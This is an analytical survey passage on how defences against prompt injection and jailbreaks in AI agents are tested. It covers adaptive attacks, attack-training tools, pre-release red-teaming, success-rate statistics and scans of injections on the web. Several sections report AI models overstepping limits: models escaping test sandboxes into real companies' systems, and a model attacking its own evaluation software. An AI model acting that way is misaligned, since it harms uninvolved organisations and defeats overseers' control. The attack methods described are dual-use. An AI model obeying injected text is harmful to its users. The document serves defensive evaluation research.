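Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that defences for language models faced weaker tests than image classifiers had a decade earlier. Designers often tested their defences with a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections, or ran a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, each designed against one defence by someone who knows how it works.

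Nasr and colleagues used four methods, and for each defence they picked the one they thought most likely to succeed. The first uses the model's internal calculations to improve the attack. The second trains another language model to write attacks, and the third evolves a population of attacks by keeping and varying the best. For the fourth, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants. All four work by repeatedly proposing an attack, scoring it and revising it. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all.

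The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted text in a prompt had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the evolved attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate program that screens inputs, did best of the filters but still failed 71% of the time.

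The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions must come from the injected text. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

People did better than the programs. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one of several hundred competitors succeeded in every case.

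These attacks were variants of known ones. Nasr and colleagues say that they deliberately relied on existing ideas and that careful tuning was enough. Most of the defences therefore failed without a new class of attack, and a defence that cannot stop a retuned old attack is unlikely to stop an unknown one that reaches the model the same way.

### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

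If fixed lists are too easy, developers can generate fresh attacks automatically and train on those. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether finding more attacks produces a better defence. The team, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, compared two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write indirect prompt injections and rewards it whenever an agent carries out the injected task.

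Both tools attacked the same agents on 560 simulated tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained two copies of the agent on each collection, one with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the agent to copy what it did before the injection was added, and one with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

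The final test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, and three held-out attacks. ChatInject uses prepared texts that imitate chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search based on the one Nasr and colleagues used, rewrite the injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
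|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but this could be due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report for the news site Help Net Security, calls this a small, tough test. Only the first row shows a big difference, of eight tasks, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten if the two agents' results were independent. Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a count of the tasks on which only one of them failed would allow a more precise test, but the paper does not report that count. Three out of four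 is also weak evidence, because a fair coin lands on heads at least three times in four tosses 31% of the time.

The Llama rows are even weaker evidence about the effect of collection size, since the two collections there were nearly equal, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so 19 out of 40 does not mean that attackers would hijack 47.5% of ordinary tasks. The experiment refutes the assumption that a tool with a higher success rate must supply better training material, but it does not establish that larger collections are generally worse.

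### Many wordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues think that the tools got stuck on techniques that worked. A tool that has learned to claim that the user's task is already complete, for example, can earn its reward by making the same claim on every task. Both tools include a correction for this, but the corrections respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), on another automated attack tool, cites the same problem and reports the variety of techniques as a separate result.

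To compare techniques instead of wordings, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a vector x, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then searched for a small "dictionary" D of 32 basic techniques such that

x ≈ Dγ

with most of the entries in γ equal to zero. Each attack thus becomes a mixture of a few basic techniques. For a new attack, another language model grades how fully the nearest techniques in the dictionary explain it, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

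They built dictionaries from growing portions of each collection and applied them to the ChatInject attacks. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after about the first fifth of the run. The thousands of later attacks therefore added little that helped explain ChatInject.

This supports the account but does not rule out others. The score covers a single held-out attack, and nobody has compared the language model's grades with human ones. The account also does not explain why PISmith's collection should do worse than RL-Hammer's, since both levelled off. He and colleagues say they have not shown that a lack of variety is the only cause. A direct test would cut both collections to the same size, vary only the number of techniques, and retrain the agent on each.

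### The PIPETTE remedy and its results

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built in response, changes both halves of the process. Its attack tool earns an extra reward for each attack of

success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0 and "explained" is the score from the current dictionary. A failed attack earns nothing, however original, and a successful copy of an old technique earns almost nothing extra. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, so a new technique soon stops paying.

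The second half trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the researchers know which text they injected, so they can also compare how likely the agent would be to write each word if told to ignore that text and if told to obey it. They reward the words that are more likely when the agent is told to ignore it. This is meant to keep the agent from learning to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which would block the attack but leave the user's task undone.

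Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks with the same training methods as before were hijacked on 8 and 1 of the 40 tasks for Qwen3-4B and on 4 and 2 for Llama, the best result in every row. The complete system also did well on larger models. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks hijacked by the two attacks that keep rewriting themselves.

| Agent | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
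| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The agents mostly stayed useful. Without an attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before hardening. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, by contrast, had cut Llama's rate from 40% to 15%. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task 87.5% to 90% of the time with PIPETTE, down from 97.5% without it.

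It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from variety. PIPETTE's tool also found the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and broke the most tasks, 70.54%. It trained on 12 tasks at each step, while the older tools trained on four. Over 250 steps, each of the 560 tasks came up about five times for PIPETTE and about twice for the others. This extra training could have produced more varied attacks even without the new reward.

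The low rates in the table also depend on a weak attacker. He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters to write the attacks and gave it no instructions about PIPETTE. The attacks learned from repeated attempts, but they were not adaptive by the definition used here. The Meta-SecAlign results show how much the attacker can matter. The genetic search hijacked Meta-SecAlign in 12.5% of cases here, but Nasr and colleagues' version succeeded 96% of the time in their own tests. *PISmith* (2026), the paper that introduced the tool, reports first-attempt success of up to 99% against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign on tasks that did not involve an agent. The tasks and attackers differ too much for a direct comparison, but PIPETTE's low rates could also rise under attacks designed to break it.

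### When the attacker is more capable than the target, or less

The strength of attacking models changes over time, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody invents a new technique. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the attacker's strength affects jailbreaks. They had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using four published methods that imitate how people argue with a chatbot. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because models with it tend to refuse to attack. Each attacker got up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

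The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Scores in the social sciences, such as psychology, predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, and rapidly once the target's score was higher.

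To describe this curve, they transformed both the scores and the success rate p with logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They then fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(success rate) = a + b × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

With made-up values of a = 0.5 and b = 2, an attacker that scores 62% has a gap of 0 against a target that also scores 62%, and the attack succeeds 62% of the time. Against a target that scores 85%, the gap is about −1.25 and the attack succeeds 12% of the time.

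The fit was good for most models, but four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. So a developer can make a model more resistant than the curve predicts. The curve also implies that new models should be harder to jailbreak with today's attackers, and that a product that stays on an old model becomes easier to attack each time a more capable open model comes out.

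Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective. They represented a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and read the success rate off the curve. This is the least convincing step, because a person's skill at manipulation may have little to do with their exam results. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people broke defences that the automated search could not. The most capable target in Panfilov and colleagues' study was OpenAI's o3, from early 2025. Many models are now more capable, so researchers could check the forecast against real testers.

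The trend may not hold for prompt injection. In He and colleagues' results without added defences, Llama-3.1-8B was the worst of the three agents at ordinary tasks, yet the same small attacker hijacked it least often. A jailbroken chatbot only has to answer, but a hijacked agent has to carry out the attacker's task, such as finding a file and sending it to someone, and a weak agent may fail at that. Three models from different developers are too few to establish the opposite trend, but these results are a reason not to apply the jailbreak curve to the firm's email assistant.

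### Whether a held-out attack can represent an unknown one

A held-out attack is new to the model, but the researchers who chose it knew about it. Even if they had drawn a handful of techniques at random from all those that attackers will ever use, a perfect score would leave a lot of room for failure. A defence that fails against a share q of all techniques would stop all n techniques in such a test with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A defence that fails against 39% of techniques would therefore have a 5% chance of a perfect score on six, and one that fails against 63% would have the same chance on three.

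Researchers choose attacks that they can automate, score and fit into a benchmark, so the selection is far from random. All of Kang and colleagues' attacks altered a picture, and all of He and colleagues' put text into something the agent reads while it works. The two benchmarks in the PIPETTE study share email and banking tools and some of the attackers' goals, because one benchmark extends the other. Tests like these can estimate how well a defence will work against new variants, but they cannot represent an attack that enters through a part of the system the benchmark leaves out, for the same reason that filling in a threat model does not reveal a missing category.

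Failing a test on unseen attacks is more informative than passing one. When a model scores 89 on the attack it trained on and 37.5 on six others, its developers learn that it depends on knowing the attack in advance, and this holds whatever attacks come next. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that any such test, when the defense passes it, can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Someone other than the designer can also choose the attacks after the design is fixed. Nasr and colleagues' competition came closest to this, since the defences were already public and the participants could try anything they thought of. But the participants worked within scenarios the organisers had set up, so they could find new wordings and tricks more easily than new entry points into the system.

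In a stricter experiment, researchers would freeze several defended agents, wait a year, and then test them against every applicable attack published in the meantime, recording whether each was a new variant or a new class. They could use the versions that companies test for security before a release. They would have to report attacks that need an ability the frozen agents lack as untested, because omitting them without saying so would make the defence look stronger than it is. Protection seems most likely to carry over to the new variants but not to the new classes. In that case, held-out tests would still be useful for choosing between defences, but a good score would be little evidence of protection against the next new class.

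## Security tests of products before release

Before releasing an agent, a company usually has people and programs attack it to find weaknesses in the version that customers are about to get. The company uses the results of this pre-deployment evaluation to decide whether to release the agent, fix it or hold it back. The results are also a short-term forecast, because an attack that works for the testers will probably work for a criminal who thinks of it after launch.

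### From threat model to release decision

Suppose a software company wants to sell the email assistant. Its threat model describes outsiders who can only send email and who want customer records or a fraudulent payment. The company first decides which of these outsiders its testers will imitate. Testers can use a list of published attacks to imitate someone who sends the same known trick to thousands of firms, but they need time, skill and knowledge of the defences to imitate a fraudster who spends a month on one rich target.

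The testers then build scenarios. A common method pairs a user task, the agent's legitimate job, with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. The travel environment in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, has 20 user tasks and seven injection tasks, enough for 140 pairs. In one user task, the agent reads a hotel's reviews and books a room if the rating is high enough, and an attacker could have written one of those reviews. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task. The testers should also record whether it completes the user task, because an agent that ignores all outside text would otherwise get a perfect score.

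The company should decide what attack success rate it will accept before anyone sees the test results, when the launch date has less influence on the decision. If it expects 100,000 attempts a year to steal records from its customers and would tolerate at most 100 successes, the highest acceptable rate is 0.1%. It could accept a higher rate for attacks that only produce a silly reply.

Suppose human testers and attack programs then steal records in 2% of attempts. The company could retrain the model, or make the assistant ask the user before it sends an attachment to a new address. It then has to rerun the old attacks, which is known as regression testing, to check whether the fix works and whether it has reopened an earlier hole. The testers and programs also need time to try new attacks on the repaired version, because the fix may have its own weaknesses. For example, the assistant may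 base its request for approval on forged facts, as happened in Choi and colleagues' experiments. If attacks still succeed more than 0.1% of the time, the company can delay the launch or sell the assistant without the ability to send attachments.

OpenAI went through a similar cycle with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and started new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The release also depended on what an attacker could do with the model. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards even for internal use. The company paused work that did not meet the new requirements and says it restarted one large training run only on August 28, six days before the launch.

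### Old attacks at 11% and new ones at 81%

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much the result of a security test depends on who writes the attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The model was one of the most resistant to hijacking on the AgentDojo benchmark.

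CAISI's staff first spent several days repairing errors in AgentDojo and adding more serious injection tasks. The new tasks tested whether an attacker could make the agent run a program from an unknown website, send out the user's files in bulk, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently did so in all three cases.

They and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and measured success on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked, without adaptation, in the travel, banking and workplace-chat environments.

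This experiment held out the user tasks, whereas PIPETTE and similar studies hold out the attacks. It therefore shows that an attacker does not need to know what the agent will be doing when it reads the planted text. A customer who had relied on the 11% figure would have underestimated the danger about sevenfold. The attackers needed only existing classes of attack and some time with the new model to reach the higher success rate.

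CAISI also warns against relying on averages. Across five injection tasks, the agent followed the injected instructions 57% of the time, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing files succeeded less often than average, while running a malicious program, which can give the attacker control of the user's computer, succeeded often. A company that sets a threshold only for the average could approve a product that fails on the task that matters most.

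### A competition against 13 models

About a year later, CAISI and the UK institute analysed a much larger test with several AI companies and Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

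That result is weak evidence that the models fail often, because the competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. A model that failed on average once in 10,000 attempts would have an 85% chance of failing at least once in 19,000. The differences between models are more informative. CAISI found that they were large and that more capable models were not consistently safer.

After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken the more resistant models were likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. A vendor whose assistant runs on a less resistant model can therefore use new attacks on more resistant models to forecast which attacks are likely to work on its own product.

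Replaying old attacks can make a new model look more secure than it is. If the new model is more resistant than the models the attacks were developed against, most of them will fail, even if a determined attacker could write one that succeeds.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Competitions end, and human testers are expensive, so companies also train models to attack their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser.

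OpenAI's attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and try again several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker gets better feedback than a criminal would. OpenAI hopes that this feedback and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

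In the one example OpenAI published, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker can also steer the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

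In response to these finds, OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all users. The browser was already in use, so this test took place between versions rather than before the first release. OpenAI calls the attacks a new class of prompt injection, but by the definition used here they are variants, because the text still arrives in something the agent reads and still works as a command.

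The post gives no success rates before or after the update. It also does not show that outsiders would have found the same attacks, which matters for using the attacker as a forecasting tool. OpenAI could test this by keeping a dated list of the attacks its attacker finds, then publishing how many later appeared outside the company and how long they took to appear.

### What the published rates count

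Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Similar-looking figures in these cards can measure very different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test of indirect prompt injection in which the defence success rate, averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

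The card also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026. Averaged over the things the attacker wanted the agent to do, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attack success fell about eighteenfold on the internal test and about threefold on the outside one. The outside test counts 15 attempts instead of one, which reduces the difference between two models, but if attempts were independent, this would only turn an eighteenfold improvement into a fourteenfold one. The gap is probably also due to OpenAI training its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses in the internal test. The outside figure seems a better guide to how Astra will do against attackers outside OpenAI, though even those attacks were months old when Astra came out.

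Anthropic also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Anthropic's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, whereas OpenAI's was 27.0%, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%.

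Outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But in coding and computer-use tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. Prompt injection comes from outsiders, while malicious requests come from the user, so a new model can become safer against outside attackers while also becoming more useful to malicious users.

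Success rates also depend on where the agent works and what protects it. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded against three Claude models. The first two rows come from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 system card, the next two from its report on Opus 4.8, and the last from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model (2026) | Where the agent worked | Extra safeguards | Successful attacks |
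|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | No | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen | No | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | No | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Yes | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not specified | 0% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would think Opus 4.6 was immune. The email assistant might use a smaller, cheaper model, whose results are also mixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical screens. A firm whose assistant only reads text might accept that weakness, but it would have to test again before letting the assistant operate a screen.

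### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, as the AgentWorm trials suggested. CAISI repeated each of its five injection tasks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen for up to 200 attempts. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

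| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overstates the danger each time, probably because some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeed in 37% of the test cases and succeed on 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%. The average success rate over all cases is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the measured figures. Other mixtures might fit as well, and attacks in the 37% may succeed with more attempts.

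On this reading, further attempts at a hard case gain the attacker little, and a sensible attacker would move on to another target or goal. The number of attempts that matters therefore depends on the threat model. A fraudster who wants one firm's records will keep trying, so that firm should look at the success rate after many attempts. If 0.2% of single attempts work, someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms can expect about 20 successes, even if a second attempt would add few more.

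### No failures in 10,000 tests

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 tests, p is about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests without a failure are not enough to tell. Nobody hijacked Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but the same calculation allows a rate of up to 2.3%, so that result is far from showing that prompt injection is solved.

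The formula also gives the number of tests needed to show that a product meets a threshold. To demonstrate an attack success rate below 0.1%, the email company needs about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks. If one attack succeeds, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

These bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble future attacks. If the company generated its 10,000 tests by rewording 50 attacks, they might contain little more information than 50 tests, and 50 tests without a successful attack are consistent with a success rate of almost 6%. The bounds also apply only to the version tested, with the same model, tools and safeguards.

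### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close each test came to failing. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a harmful request that it refuses once may succeed if someone sends it a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Even when every request in a small test has a low probability, testers can use the pattern among the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

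Write p(n) for the probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst that a tester should expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly with the score at the high end. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor.

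Suppose a test of 1,000 requests puts p(100) at 0.1% and p(1,000) at 1%. With natural logarithms, −log p(n) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives the forecast below.

| Number of requests | −log p(n) | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
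| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

Risk can also build up when no single request is dangerous. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a specific piece of harmful information. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they might lead a company to release a product it should have fixed.

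A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but it can still distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. The forecasts depend heavily on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. The most important limitation for security is that the large set came from the same source as the small one. Attackers change their requests when they see what fails, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

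### Attack classes missing from the tests

These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. For a class of attack that the testers left out, n is zero. Zero tests produce zero failures whatever the failure rate, so the evaluation is compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%. Another 10,000 tests of a different class would not narrow this range.

The email company might test 10,000 injections that try to make the assistant send out a file immediately, and find that none succeed. Those tests would not show whether the assistant would resist a false note that sits in memory for three weeks. Leaving out this kind of attack is worse than leaving out a random sample of attacks, because criminals who fail with immediate injections will look for another method. The company could apply Jones and colleagues' method to its results, but the forecast would describe only the worst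 of a larger number of immediate injections. Jones and colleagues note that programs that search for failures can also miss behaviour by searching "over the wrong attack surface".

Most tests of agents treat the agent as the victim and look for an outsider who can hijack it. An incident in July 2026 exposed a larger omission, which is that the agent itself can be the attacker. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment during a test. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted any instructions, and Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation.

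Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A threat model for such a test therefore has to include the model being tested and everyone it could reach if the isolation fails.

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI placed a second string in the surrounding test software, which the model was not supposed to search. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the test software in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

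Ten runs would miss a behaviour that occurs in 55.4% of runs only about three times in 10,000, so a very small test would have been enough once somebody had thought of it. OpenAI chose problems that would bring the behaviour out, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Astra made no attacks in this test, but OpenAI warns that this "does not establish" that the model will respect every limit on its authority elsewhere.

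OpenAI added other tests for related behaviour. In one, the agent could find a simulated message board with instructions encouraging it to act improperly. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. These tests will help to catch a repeat of what happened in July, but OpenAI added them after the behaviour had done harm.

### Testing after release

A vendor gains most from early testing when stopping an attack requires a change to the product's design. Before launch, the email company can remove the assistant's ability to send attachments without breaking anything that customers depend on. Until then, only the company's testers have access to the product. Customers can also compare the test results if the vendor states what it counts in its rates.

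The case for continuing to test after release is that earlier results go out of date. Attackers learn, as CAISI's testers did in January 2025. Tests also become less informative. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had stopped failing them. The product changes as well. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that runs continuously gives an attacker more time and more chances to repeat an attempt than one that works for ten minutes at a user's request, and tests of short tasks would not measure this.

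Continued testing can also draw on real attacks. OpenAI plans to feed techniques it sees outsiders use into its automated attacker, so that it can look for variants and train the browser agent against them. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating their forecasts from live traffic, which would show a developer when the most dangerous requests were getting closer to success. Both methods work better when the vendor can see more of what attackers do. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like fraud against people, will never be fully "solved", so a vendor that treats its launch evaluation as final is relying on a forecast that new attacks would soon make wrong.

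## Attacks observed in use, and why many workable ones are not

Testers decide which attacks to try, so a test cannot show which attacks criminals will choose. Researchers have to look outside the laboratory to learn that. Several groups have recently searched the public web and marketplaces that offer tools for AI agents. They found thousands of prompt injections, but most were crude, and many came from website owners trying to keep AI companies' software off their pages.

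### Two scans of the public web

Google published the results of one such search in April 2026. Its threat-intelligence staff first used a program to search Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month, for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google therefore used its language model, Gemini, to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people then checked the results.

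Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in summaries, and some told assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or jokes. Researchers had published more advanced methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

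Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It used the same method throughout, so the rise did not come from a change of method. But Google did not publish the number of malicious injections. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain by chance. It is also unclear whether the 32% refers to pages or websites.

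An academic study of the same archive shows why that difference matters. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After manual checks, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in a million. These pages belonged to just 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Adding results from two other search services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. One wording, which asks the model for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A single site owner can therefore change the page count by several per cent overnight.

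The table gives the purposes that Khodayari and colleagues assigned. An injection can have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI agents | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
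| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were requests for the system prompt, and four were requests for other secrets. Site operators had placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, often in technical headers that human visitors never see. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but an operator who puts a request for random numbers in a header probably wants to spoil the data that scrapers collect.

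They also tested whether these injections work by giving 100 of them to 13 models, each in four page formats, and asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, because stripping the formatting also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. With the raw page the overall rate was 0.2%, although some models failed because they could not process so much text. None of the models had tools, so the figures measure how often they followed an instruction, not how often an attack led to a theft or a payment.

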